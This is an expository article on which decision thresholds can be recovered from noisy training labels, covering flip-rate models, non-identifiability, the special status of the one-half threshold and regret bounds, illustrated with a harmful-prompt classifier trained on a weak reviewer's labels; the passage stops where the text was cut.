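# Which decision thresholds can be learned from noisy labels

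## Noisy labels, posteriors and decision thresholds

Label noise is the machine-learning term for wrong labels in training data. A classifier learns to sort items into classes from examples that people or models have already labeled, and some of those labels are nearly always wrong. The standard mathematical treatment goes back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who in 1988 studied labels that flip at random at one fixed rate. Later work has loosened that assumption. A classifier trained on noisy labels can often still learn which of two classes is more likely, provided the errors are of a suitable kind, but it usually can't learn whether the chance of one class exceeds 10%.

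Suppose a company wants to catch harmful requests to its chatbot. A cheap reviewer (a small model, or a person working fast) labels a few hundred thousand prompts "harmful" or "harmless", and the company trains a much stronger model on those labels. The stronger model gives each new prompt a score between 0 and 1, which the company uses to decide which prompts a person reads. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such classifier, lists allowing, blocking, logging, routing and escalating among the decisions that classifiers already support. The company wants a person to read every prompt with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. A cutoff of 0.10 on the model's score may not select those prompts, because the model learned from the reviewer's labels, and some of those labels are wrong.

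Real labels of this type can be quite bad. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026), six university students re-labeled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers. They reversed the original label on 27.5% of the prompts, changing 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The prompts were ones on which an ensemble of classifiers had been unsure, so 27.5% is not the error rate of the whole dataset. The students' labels can't be treated as the truth either, because where several students judged the same prompt, their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new labels do seem somewhat better than the old ones, but the evidence is a small difference in F1, which combines missed harms and false alarms. A classifier trained on the new labels scored 0.811 on held-out data, compared with 0.800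 for the old labels.

### Two labels and two probabilities

Every item has a **clean label**, which is the correct one, and a **noisy label**, which is the one in the dataset and may be wrong. It also has features, which are the classifier's input. The **clean posterior**, η, is the probability that an item's clean label is positive given its features. The **noisy posterior**, η̄, is the probability that its noisy label is positive given the same features. In the running example, the features are the text of a prompt and "positive" means harmful, so given that text, η is the probability that the prompt is harmful and η̄ is the probability that the reviewer calls it harmful.

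The clean posterior need not be 0 or 1, even with a perfect reviewer. The same question about picking locks can come from a locksmith or from a burglar, and the text alone does not settle which. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, make this explicit: label noise is a further uncertainty on top of the one that the features leave open. (In practice the two are hard to tell apart. When two of Ferrao's students disagree about a prompt, one of them may have slipped, or the prompt may really be ambiguous.)

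A **threshold** t is a cut-off on the clean posterior η, and its **level set** is the boundary in feature space where η equals t. Only prompts on one side of this boundary go to a person. If all mistakes count equally, as in 0-1 error, the best threshold is one half, because calling an item positive is wrong with probability 1 − η and calling it negative is wrong with probability η. The rule that uses this threshold is the **Bayes classifier**, and no other rule that uses the same features makes fewer mistakes on average. The best threshold is not one half when missing an attack is worse than having someone read a harmless prompt, or when the classifier may decline to answer.

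### How noise moves the posterior

Two **flip rates** describe the reviewer's mistakes. The rate ρ₊ is the chance that the reviewer marks a harmful prompt harmless, and ρ₋ is the chance that the reviewer marks a harmless prompt harmful. When the two are equal, ρ stands for both.

The percentages from Ferrao and colleagues are shares of all the prompts, not flip rates. Even if we treat the students' labels as clean, ρ₊ is 15.2% divided by the share of prompts that the students called harmful, so it is larger than 15.2%.

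A noisy label can come out positive in two ways:

- The clean label is positive, which has probability η, and the reviewer gets it right, which has probability 1 − ρ₊. Together: (1 − ρ₊)η.
- The clean label is negative, which has probability 1 − η, and the reviewer gets it wrong, which has probability ρ₋. Together: ρ₋(1 − η).

The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

η̄ = (1 − ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1 − η)

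Collecting the terms in η gives a form that is easier to read:

η̄ = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η

For fixed flip rates, η̄ is a straight-line function of η, running from ρ₋ at η = 0 to 1 − ρ₊ at η = 1. With ρ₊ = ρ₋ = 0.2 it becomes η̄ = 0.2 + 0.6η, so η̄ ranges only from 0.2 to 0.8. A prompt that is certainly harmless still has a one-in-five chance of being marked "harmful", and a prompt that is certainly harmful has only a four-in-five chance.

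If the strong model has learned η̄ accurately, its lowest possible output is 0.20, so every prompt exceeds the company's cut-off of 0.10 and goes to the human readers. To get the result it wanted, the company needs a cut-off of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, which it can work out only if it knows the flip rate. A cut-off of one half would need no adjustment under this noise.

Anyone who knows the flip rates can run the relation backwards, as Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, do:

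η = (η̄ − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

The denominator shows why nearly all work on the subject assumes that ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the line is flat, so η̄ equals ρ₋ whatever η is, and the noisy label carries no information about the clean one. When the sum is above 1, the line slopes downward, and a "harmful" label is evidence that the item is harmless.

### Kinds of noise

The relation holds for each item separately, so it still holds when flip rates vary between items. Noise models differ in what the flip rates can depend on.

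| Noise model | Flip rates | Noisy posterior | Always keeps the order of η? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant rate | ρ for every item and both labels, below ½ | ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η | Yes |
| Class-dependent | ρ₊ and ρ₋, constant across items, sum below 1 | ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η | Yes |
| Symmetric item-dependent | ρ(x), the same for both labels, below ½ | ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))η | No |
| Item- and label-dependent | ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x), sum below 1 for each item | ρ₋(x) + (1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x))η | No |

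Angluin and Laird's model assumes a constant noise rate. This fits a reviewer who occasionally presses the wrong button by accident, but few other cases.

**Class-dependent noise** lets the reviewer make one kind of mistake more often than the other. In *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) give the example of annotators who mistake wolves for huskies at a roughly steady rate, whatever the photograph looks like. The two error rates only have to sum to less than 1, so one of them can exceed one half. In the survey chapter *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) points out that this matters when the labels come from another model, because that model can be biased on part of the data and wrong there more often than right.

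**Symmetric item-dependent noise** lets some items be harder than others, but for any given item the reviewer is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a blurry X-ray is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. If the blur makes diseased and healthy X-rays equally easy to mislabel, the noise is symmetric. The constant rate is a special case of both this model and class-dependent noise, but neither of those two models contains the other.

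The broadest model lets the flip rates depend on both the item and its clean label, and it's probably the realistic one for harmful prompts. Attackers disguise harmful requests as harmless, but few people do the reverse, so ρ₊ should be high and ρ₋ low on disguised prompts. The re-labelling by Ferrao and colleagues is consistent with this. It changed the label from safe to harmful on 18.7% of the prompts that the original dataset marked as adversarial and on 7.0% of the others. This doesn't prove that the flip rate differs, because these percentages also depend on what share of each group is harmful.

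The term "instance-dependent noise" has two meanings. In the 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues, it means the symmetric kind. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), it covers noise that depends on both the item and the label. A theorem that is true for the narrow sense can be false for the broad one, as the theorem about one half is.

**Order-preserving noise**, also called monotone noise, requires that an item with a higher clean posterior also have a higher noisy posterior. This restriction is separate from the others because it doesn't specify what the flip rates can depend on. Constant and class-dependent noise always satisfy it, because the noisy posterior is an increasing linear function of the clean one. Symmetric item-dependent noise may not. For example, suppose a well-disguised prompt has η = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.4, and a blunter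 one has η = 0.7 and a flip rate of 0.05. Their noisy posteriors are 0.58 and 0.68, so the prompt more likely to be harmful now ranks lower, although both remain above one half.

Noise can depend on both the label and the item and still preserve the order. Menon and colleagues describe a family of such noise in which flip rates are highest for items near η = ½ and fall off on either side, with an extra condition on the gap between the two rates. This is a fair model of an honest annotator who finds borderline cases hard, but a poor one when prompts are disguised, since the prompts that fool the annotator may be the ones that are almost surely harmful.

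### What more data cannot settle

A quantity is **identified** when unlimited noisy data, together with the stated assumptions, fix its value. It is unidentified when two different truths would produce the same data. Suppose prompts come in two types, the reviewer calls 26% of the first type and 74% of the second type harmful, and the noise has one constant but unknown rate. Then two stories fit equally well:

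- ρ = 0.2, and the clean posteriors are 0.1 and 0.9.
- ρ = 0.1, and the clean posteriors are 0.2 and 0.8.

A company with a threshold of 0.15 should send the first type to a person under the second story and leave it alone under the first. No amount of this data can show which story is true. Under both stories, the first type is more likely harmless and the second type is more likely harmful.

Having too little data is a different problem. With a hundred labels on the first type of prompt, the observed share of "harmful" marks has a standard error of about 0.044, so the 26% is uncertain. With a million labels, the standard error drops to about 0.0004. But the extra labels only make the estimate of η̄ more precise. They don't help distinguish a clean posterior of 0.1 from one of 0.2, which requires a further assumption or another kind of evidence.

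The example uses the simplest noise model, and more general models allow even more explanations of the same data. For class-dependent noise, *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that neither the flip rates nor the distributions of the classes are identifiable without further structural assumptions. *MIND* (2026), a paper on labels produced by models, treats the same lack of identifiability as the core difficulty of item-dependent noise.

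In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two worlds. Each of two weak supervisors makes the same predictions in both worlds, even on an unlimited supply of items. A student trained on the first supervisor's predictions has a mean squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Without clean labels, any procedure for predicting whether the student's error will be higher or lower than the supervisor's will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. The result is for linear students and squared error, so it doesn't directly apply to thresholds, but the failure has the same form.

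### Students of weak supervisors

The company in the running case is using weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model, the **student**, trains on labels from a less capable labeller, the **weak supervisor**. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They then compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. On language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the supervisor and the large model trained on correct labels. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. But the student is trained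 to predict the supervisor's labels, and Burns and colleagues say that with infinite data, simply fitting those labels should lead to perfect imitation. In this report's terms, the student's output for a prompt estimates η̄, the probability that the supervisor will label it "harmful".

Real students stop short of that limit, which is why they can beat their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the existing explanations by the advantage they attribute to the student: more capacity than the supervisor, heavier or different regularisation (a penalty that discourages close fitting), or an early end to training. According to *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student that trains for too long drifts back towards its supervisor's error. *Trust Functions* (2026) observes that weakly supervised students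 still do worse than students trained on correct labels.

If the supervisor is a fixed model that always gives the same prompt the same answer, and the student sees everything the supervisor saw, then η̄ is 0 or 1 for every prompt, whatever η is, and ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) equals exactly 1. This is the flat case, in which the noisy label gives no information about the clean posterior. Any gradation in the student's outputs must then come from elsewhere, such as limited data or what the student learned before training on the labels. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues avoided hard labels by training on the supervisor's own probabilities, which gives the student graded targets, although the gradation still comes from the supervisor.

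## Why the threshold at one half survives and the others do not

Suppose the student has learned the noisy posterior η̄ exactly, which is the most that noisy labels alone can provide. The company still has to turn its threshold t on the clean posterior into a cut-off on η̄. Menon and colleagues worked out in 2016 where that cut-off lies. Under symmetric item-dependent noise, with a flip rate ρ(x) below one half on every item x:

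η(x) > t exactly when η̄(x) > t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t)

On a given item, η̄ = ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))η. Because ρ(x) is below one half, 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive, so η̄ increases with η. Therefore η is above t exactly when η̄ is above ρ(x) + (1 − 2ρ(x))t, which equals t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t).

The correction ρ(x)(1 − 2t) is zero only if the item has no noise or t is one half, so any noise on an item shifts every other threshold.

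### Why one half

The reason is easier to see if we measure everything from one half. Menon and colleagues subtract one half from both sides of the line and get:

η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x))(η(x) − ½)

Noise multiplies an item's distance from one half by a positive number no larger than 1, so it can move an item closer to one half but not across it.

A reviewer with a flip rate of 0.2 produces the same statistics as one who labels 60% of prompts correctly and tosses a fair coin for the other 40%, since half of the coin tosses give the wrong label. The coin tosses move the share of "harmful" marks towards one half, so the company must also move its cut-off a fraction 2ρ(x) of the way from t to one half.

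| Flip rate on the item | Cut-off on η̄ for t = 0.1 | for t = 0.5 | for t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

If the flip rate is the same for every prompt, that rate is the only number the company is missing. But *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* points out that harder and more ambiguous items tend to attract more wrong labels, and when the flip rate varies in this way, each prompt needs its own cut-off. In the 2018 version of their paper, Menon and colleagues conclude that optimal classification at any threshold other than one half requires knowing each item's flip rate, which is unknown. They had wanted to extend their result from accuracy to other common measures, such as the F-score and the balanced error (the average of the two classes' error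 rates), but the extension fails because the best threshold for those measures is generally not one half.

The condition that ρ(x) is below one half must hold for each item, not just on average. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* similarly requires the noisy label to stay informative given the item's features, and points out that agreeing with the clean label on average doesn't guarantee this. A reviewer who is right about 95% of all prompts could still be wrong about 60% of the prompts in a language it reads badly. If such a prompt has η = 0.9, its noisy posterior is 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, which is below one half even though η is above it.

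Part of this result was already known. Menon and colleagues credit two 2015 papers, by Awasthi and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues, with a similar observation for separable classes, where the features determine every label and η is always 0 or 1. Every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 then selects the same items, so a company could cut η̄ at one half whatever threshold it intended to use. One half differs from the other thresholds only when some items are ambiguous, and the proof by Menon and colleagues covers those items.

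*Label Noise* (2024) uses "immunity" to mean that minimising 0-1 error on noisy labels also minimises it on clean ones, so a learner can ignore the noise. The theorem guarantees immunity only for learners flexible enough to find where η̄ crosses one half. A simulation by Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, shows how a less flexible learner can fail. They drew 90% of their items from one bell-shaped cloud and 10% from another, then flipped 30% of the training labels at random. Two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine, stayed fairly close to the best possible error rate of 7.0%, particularly with a lot of data. Linear discriminant analysis had done especially well on clean labels, but with noisy labels it did not stay close to that rate, and more data did not close the gap. It models each class as a single cloud,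 but after the flips each noisy class is a mixture of two.

### Two worlds with the same labels

The cut-off depends on ρ(x), and the earlier example with two types of prompt showed that we can't learn the flip rate from noisy labels even when it is constant. An example with four types shows more clearly which decisions this leaves open. The reviewer marks the four types "harmful" at rates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. In world A, the reviewer never makes a mistake. In world B, the reviewer flips 20% of all labels, and the clean posteriors are (η̄ − 0.2)/0.6.

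| Type of prompt | Noisy posterior (both worlds) | Clean posterior in world A | Clean posterior in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Suppose the company automatically blocks any prompt that is at least 80% likely to be harmful. In world A it should block only type 4, while in world B it should block type 3 as well. The labels are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only the labels gets type 3 wrong in one of them. Low thresholds have the same problem. At 0.2, type 1 needs a reader in world A but not in world B. A threshold of one half avoids the problem because every type falls on the same side of it in both worlds.

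Both worlds have a single constant flip rate below one half and preserve the order of the items, so assuming these properties doesn't help tell the worlds apart.

No constant flip rate above 0.2 fits the labels, because type 4 would then need a clean posterior above 1. Every rate from 0 to 0.2 does fit, so the clean posterior of type 3 could be anything from 0.70 to 0.83. The company could decide how to treat type 3 if its threshold were 0.6 or 0.9, but not with a threshold of 0.8, which lies inside that range.

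If the company also knew that type 4 prompts are certainly harmful, it could infer that the flip rate is 0.2 and could then calculate every clean posterior. *MIND* also relies on an added assumption to recover item-dependent flip rates, namely that the features a network has learned contain an "anchor subspace".

### What order preservation saves

In worlds A and B the company loses the values of η but keeps the order of the prompts. When noise preserves order, sorting the prompts by η̄ also sorts them by η, so for any threshold t a single cut-off on η̄ separates the prompts with η above t from the rest. Menon and colleagues express this by writing η as a non-decreasing function of η̄. In feature space, the boundary where η equals 0.8 is still a contour line of η̄, at 0.8 in world A and at 0.68 in world B. The noisy posterior therefore has the right contour lines, but they may have the wrong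 values, except that under symmetric noise the value at one half is correct.

Ranking prompts by η̄ is enough for some purposes. A company that can read 1,000 prompts a day can pick the 1,000 with the highest η̄ without knowing the flip rate. But it can't tell whether the last of those prompts has a 10% or a 2% chance of being harmful.

Symmetric noise that varies between items can destroy the shapes too. Menon and colleagues give an example in which the flip rate is half the clean posterior, ρ(x) = η(x)/2, so the reviewer gets worse as prompts get more likely to be harmful. Substituting this into the line gives:

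η̄ = η(3/2 − η)

This curve rises until η = 0.75, where η̄ is about 0.56, and then falls. A prompt with η = 0.6 and a prompt with η = 0.9 both get a noisy posterior of 0.54, which is still above one half. The company wants to block only one of them, but no cut-off on η̄ or any rescaling of it can separate them.

If the company knows only that the noise is symmetric and below one half on each item, the situation is worse than this example suggests. Take an item with η̄ above one half and pick any clean posterior η from η̄ up to 1. The flip rate

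ρ(x) = (η − η̄) / (2η − 1)

would produce the observed η̄, and it always lies between 0 and 1 − η̄, so it is a legitimate rate. Since the flip rate can be different on each item, these choices can be made separately. The true boundary for t = 0.8 could therefore be any curve between the contour η̄ = 0.8 and the contour η̄ = 0.5.

### What the noisy posterior still reveals

Those two contours are useful in themselves, because they mark off the prompts about which there is no doubt. The interval below does not appear in the papers by Menon and colleagues, but it follows from their theorem in one step. Dividing the relation between the two distances by 1 − 2ρ(x) gives:

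η(x) − ½ = (η̄(x) − ½) / (1 − 2ρ(x))

The divisor is positive and at most 1. So the clean posterior is on the same side of one half as the noisy posterior, and at least as far from it:

- If η̄ is above one half, η lies between η̄ and 1.
- If η̄ is below one half, η lies between 0 and η̄.

A company may also have grounds for believing that the flip rate never exceeds some cap ρmax, for instance because it has audited the reviewer. The right-hand side grows in size as ρ(x) grows, so the cap gives the far end of the interval. For η̄ above one half, the upper end is

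(η̄ − ρmax) / (1 − 2ρmax)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Below one half the same formula gives the lower end, with 0 as the floor.

| Noisy posterior | Range of η with a cap of 0.05 | with a cap of 0.1 | with a cap of 0.2 | with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.55 to 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.70 to 1 |
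| 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |

A cap on the flip rate helps most for prompts whose noisy posterior η̄ is near one half. At η̄ = 0.9, a cap of 0.1 adds nothing, because a reviewer who flipped more than 10% of the labels on that prompt could not have labeled it "harmful" 90% of the time.

Symmetric noise, then, only lowers confidence. If a student accurately estimates a prompt's η̄ as 0.8, the prompt is at least 80% likely to be harmful, and the company can block it. The company should not block prompts with η̄ at or below 0.5. For prompts between 0.5 and 0.8, the labels don't determine whether to block.

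The threshold for human reading works the other way round. Prompts with η̄ below 0.10 don't need a reader, prompts above one half do, and those in between are undecided. If the company applies its cut-off of 0.10 to η̄, it will send people every prompt they need to see, along with many they don't. For a safety filter, this is less harmful than missing prompts that need a reader. If the flip rate were capped at 0.2, only prompts with η̄ between 0.10 and 0.26 would be undecided.

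All of this assumes that the student's output is η̄. A network that has overfitted its training labels can be overconfident about what the reviewer would say, and the interval does not account for that.

### When one half moves as well

The interval and the special place of one half both depend on symmetric flips. Menon and colleagues also prove the general version, for flip rates that differ between the two labels but sum to less than 1 on each item:

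η > t exactly when η̄ > (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)t + ρ₋

At t = ½ the cut-off on η̄ is (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which is one half only if the two flip rates are equal.

Suppose the reviewer misses 30% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, at the same rates on every prompt. The correct cut-off for η̄ is then 0.375. A company that cuts η̄ at 0.5 is cutting η at (0.5 − 0.05)/0.65, or about 0.69, so it passes every prompt with a clean posterior between 0.5 and 0.69 as harmless, although each is more likely to be harmful. η̄ still ranks the prompts in the same order as η because the flip rates are constant. Noise can therefore preserve the order without preserving the threshold at one half, and the reverse is also possible.

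Label noise can also change both how prompts rank and which side of one half they fall on. In another of Menon and colleagues' examples, the reviewer flags every harmful prompt but also wrongly flags some harmless ones, and only among prompts that are more likely harmless than harmful. If that false-alarm rate is 40%, a prompt with η = 0.45 gets a noisy posterior of 0.67, while a prompt with η = 0.55 stays at 0.55. The prompt that is less likely to be harmful now ranks higher and has crossed one half.

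Cannings and colleagues give the exact condition for the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers to agree on an item. For an item with η above one half and flip rates that sum to less than 1, it comes to:

ρ₊ − ρ₋ < (2η − 1)(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Equal flip rates make the left side zero, so the condition always holds. With unequal rates, it is hardest to satisfy when η is near one half or when the rates sum to nearly 1. For an unambiguously harmful prompt, η is 1 and the condition reduces to ρ₊ < ½. So if few prompts are borderline, a moderate imbalance between the flip rates has little effect at this threshold.

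If the reviewer misses half or more of the harmful prompts, a classifier that cuts the noisy posterior at one half labels every prompt harmless, because that posterior can't exceed 1 − ρ₊, which is then at most one half. The reviewer's labels may still be informative. If the reviewer misses 60% of harmful prompts and flags only 1% of harmless ones, a "harmful" mark is strong evidence that a prompt is harmful, but a cut-off of one half makes no use of it.

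Noisy confidence can also be too high when the flip rates are unequal. Suppose 30% of harmful prompts are labeled harmless and 5% of harmless prompts are labeled harmful. A prompt with η = 0.4 then has η̄ = 0.31, so the student is 69% confident that the prompt is harmless when it should be 60% confident. A prompt with η = 0.6 has η̄ = 0.44, so the student is 56% confident that it is harmless, although it is more likely to be harmful.

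Even under unequal flips, one threshold stays where it is. Setting the cut-off in the general formula equal to t and solving gives:

t = ρ₋ / (ρ₊ + ρ₋)

For flip rates of 0.3 and 0.05, the threshold that survives is 1/7, or about 0.14. It depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A company that somehow knew that its reviewer misses harmful prompts at six times the rate at which it flags harmless ones could place the threshold 1/7 correctly without knowing either rate. This would work even if the rates varied from prompt to prompt, as long as the ratio stayed the same. (This too is derived from the general formula, and Menon and colleagues don't state it.) One half survives symmetric noise only because the two rates are then equal.

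### Unknown flip rates and a known class balance

Companies seldom know that ratio. They may have a better idea of how common harmful prompts are, but Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates* that this usually can't replace knowing the flip rates. They assume class-dependent noise and, with two classes, flip rates that sum to less than 1. The learner has unlimited noisy data and is given the true share of each class, but not the flip rates. Under these assumptions, the Bayes classifier is identified only if there are two classes and each makes up half of the items.

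For two classes the proof comes down to counting unknowns. Let p be the share of prompts that are harmful and p′ the share that the reviewer marks as harmful. Then:

p′ = (1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p)

The company knows p and p′, which leaves one equation for two flip rates. Bakshi and Maity use it to eliminate ρ₊. In the notation used here, the cut-off on η̄ that matches a clean threshold of one half becomes:

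(p′ + ρ₋(2p − 1)) / (2p)

The rate ρ₋ is still unknown, and it drops out only when p = ½. The cut-off is then p′, the noisy base rate. In the example with flip rates of 0.3 and 0.05, balanced classes would give p′ = 0.375, the correct cut-off found earlier. So even in the one case where the Bayes classifier is identified, cutting η̄ at one half is wrong unless the two flip rates are equal.

The noisy base rate appears because averaging over all prompts turns η into p and η̄ into p′. The same straight line maps η to η̄ and p to p′, so a prompt whose clean posterior equals the clean base rate has a noisy posterior equal to the noisy base rate. Under class-dependent noise, anyone can therefore find the threshold at the base rate from the noisy labels, and with balanced classes that threshold is one half. Menon and colleagues mention a related result from 2015, that class-dependent noise does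 not change the best classifier for balanced error, and they show that this result fails once the noise varies between items.

With unbalanced classes it is easy to construct a case where the labels don't settle even which answer is more likely. Suppose that 10% of prompts are harmful, the reviewer marks 11.5% as harmful, and all the noisy posteriors lie between 0.05 and 0.70. Two accounts fit:

- The reviewer misses 30% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones.
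- The reviewer misses 3% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of harmless ones.

A prompt with a noisy posterior of 0.45 is about 62% likely to be harmful on the first account, where the reviewer is sloppy, and about 45% likely on the second, where the reviewer is careful. The first account requires the texts of harmful and harmless prompts to differ more than the labels suggest, while on the second the two classes really do overlap. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* proves its non-identifiability result with a similar trade between label noise and class overlap. The proof mixes a small share of one class's distribution into the other's, which creates a second candidate for the clean classes that is also consistent with the noisy data.

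Bakshi and Maity also offer a training method for the balanced case. It weights each example by the frequency of the opposite noisy label, so that the two noisy classes count equally. In a simulation with balanced classes and 2,500 training examples, the method did as well as a classifier trained on clean labels. When they made 35% of the items positive, it did worse than that classifier, even in large samples. They also point out that the noisy labels alone aren't enough to confirm that the clean classes are balanced.

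With three or more classes, the Bayes classifier is never identified, even if the classes are balanced. The proof for balanced classes permutes three of them, which amounts to very heavy noise, but milder noise also works. Suppose that 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, with class 2 recorded as 1, class 3 as 2 and class 1 as 3. An item with noisy probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 for classes 1, 2 and 3 then has clean probabilities of about 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19, so its most likely class is 2. If there is no noise, its most likely class is 1. Balanced classes stay balanced under this noise, so knowing that they are balanced does not help to determine whether the noise is present.

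Bakshi and Maity reach a different conclusion from Menon and colleagues because they assume a different kind of noise. Menon and colleagues show that the Bayes classifier can still be learned when the strength of the noise is unknown. They let the flip rate vary freely between items but require it to be the same for both labels. Bakshi and Maity hold the flip rates constant across items but let them differ by any amount between the labels, and this difference moves the correct cut-off away from one half. If we add equal flip rates to their assumptions, the correct cut-off becomes one half for every class balance, as Menon and colleagues' theorem implies.

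The company's disguised prompts fall outside both theorems, because the flip rates there probably depend on both the item and its clean label.

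## The case for training on noisy labels as they are

One option is to ignore the noise. The company trains the student on the reviewer's labels as if they were correct, cuts the student's output at one half, and never tries to find out how often the reviewer is wrong. The general procedure, empirical risk minimisation, picks from a family of classifiers the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training labels. *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, by Yilun Zhu, Jianxin Zhang, Aditya Gangrade and Clayton Scott, calls this procedure "noise-ignorant" when the labels are noisy. The paper's main claim is that no method can do much better with noisy labels alone.

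The argument is simplest when the noise has one constant rate ρ, a case that Diochnos covers in his survey. A classifier disagrees with a noisy label either because the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or because the classifier is right and the reviewer flipped the label. If the classifier's true error rate is R, the share of noisy labels it disagrees with is

R(1 − ρ) + (1 − R)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R

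With ρ = 0.2, a classifier with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 23% of the noisy labels, and one with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 26%. Both figures are much too high as estimates of the error rate, but the better classifier still has the lower one, so the company can choose between the two without a single clean label and without knowing ρ. (Diochnos's guarantee about how many labels are enough does assume a known upper limit on ρ. For this kind of noise, the company can estimate such a limit from a separate set of examples.)

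### The regret bound

Menon and colleagues extend the argument to flip rates that vary between items but are the same for both labels. They compare each classifier with the best possible one. A classifier's excess error, or regret, is its error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier, and we can measure it against clean labels or against noisy ones. If ρmax is the highest flip rate on any item, then

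clean excess error ≤ noisy excess error / (1 − 2ρmax)

The proof works item by item. Choosing the less likely answer on an item adds |2η − 1| to the chance of a mistake under clean labels and |2η̄ − 1| under noisy labels. The second quantity is (1 − 2ρ(x)) times the first, because noise shrinks η's distance from one half by that factor. The less likely answer is the same in both cases, so the clean excess error on each item is the noisy excess error divided by 1 − 2ρ(x). Replacing ρ(x) with ρmax gives the bound.

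| Highest flip rate | Multiplier on the noisy excess error | Clean excess error if the noisy one is 1 point | Labels needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 point | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | at most 1.67 points | 2.8 times |
| 0.45 | 10 | at most 10 points | 100 times |

The last column assumes that excess error falls as one over the square root of the number of labels, which is the usual worst case. A flip rate of 0.2 therefore requires a modest number of extra labels, while 0.45 requires far more. But for any ρmax below one half, the clean excess error goes to zero whenever the noisy excess error does.

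The bound applies to any classifier, but it is useful only if the noisy excess error is small, which requires a flexible model. In the 2016 version of the paper, Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio, who showed that a linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss can perform close to random guessing even under a constant flip rate.

Dividing by the worst flip rate is also pessimistic if only a few items are that noisy. Menon and colleagues prove a second bound that depends partly on the average of 1/(1 − 2ρ(x)). They illustrate it with a simulation on 16 items whose clean posteriors run from 1/16 to 1. One item has a flip rate of 0.49, and the others share a rate between 0.1 and 0.4. The excess error goes to zero in every case, and faster when the shared rate is low. This isn't much of a test, though, because the very noisy item has η = ½, so misclassifying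 it adds no excess error.

### Relative signal strength

The regret bound needs equal flip rates for the two labels, which is doubtful for disguised prompts. *Label Noise* drops that requirement. It defines the **relative signal strength** of an item as the noisy posterior's distance from one half divided by the clean posterior's distance:

(η̄ − ½) / (η − ½)

or zero if the two posteriors are on opposite sides. Under symmetric noise this is just 1 − 2ρ(x). Under other noise it can take any value from zero up. Take the reviewer who misses 30% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones:

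| Clean posterior | Noisy posterior | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.635 | 0.34 |

The zero marks a prompt on which the noisy labels point to the wrong answer. A student trained without correcting for the noise will get that prompt wrong no matter how much data it has.

For any cut-off κ, let ε be the share of items whose signal strength is κ or less. The student might get all of these items wrong. On the rest, the earlier argument works with κ in place of 1 − 2ρmax, so the clean excess error is at most ε plus the noisy excess error divided by κ. Suppose the reviewer flips 45% of the labels on 1% of prompts and 5% on all the others, and the student's noisy excess error is half a point. The regret bound on the clean excess error is then 5 points, while the new bound, with κ just under 0.9, is about 1 + 0.56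 = 1.56 points.

For two classes and n labels, the main results are:

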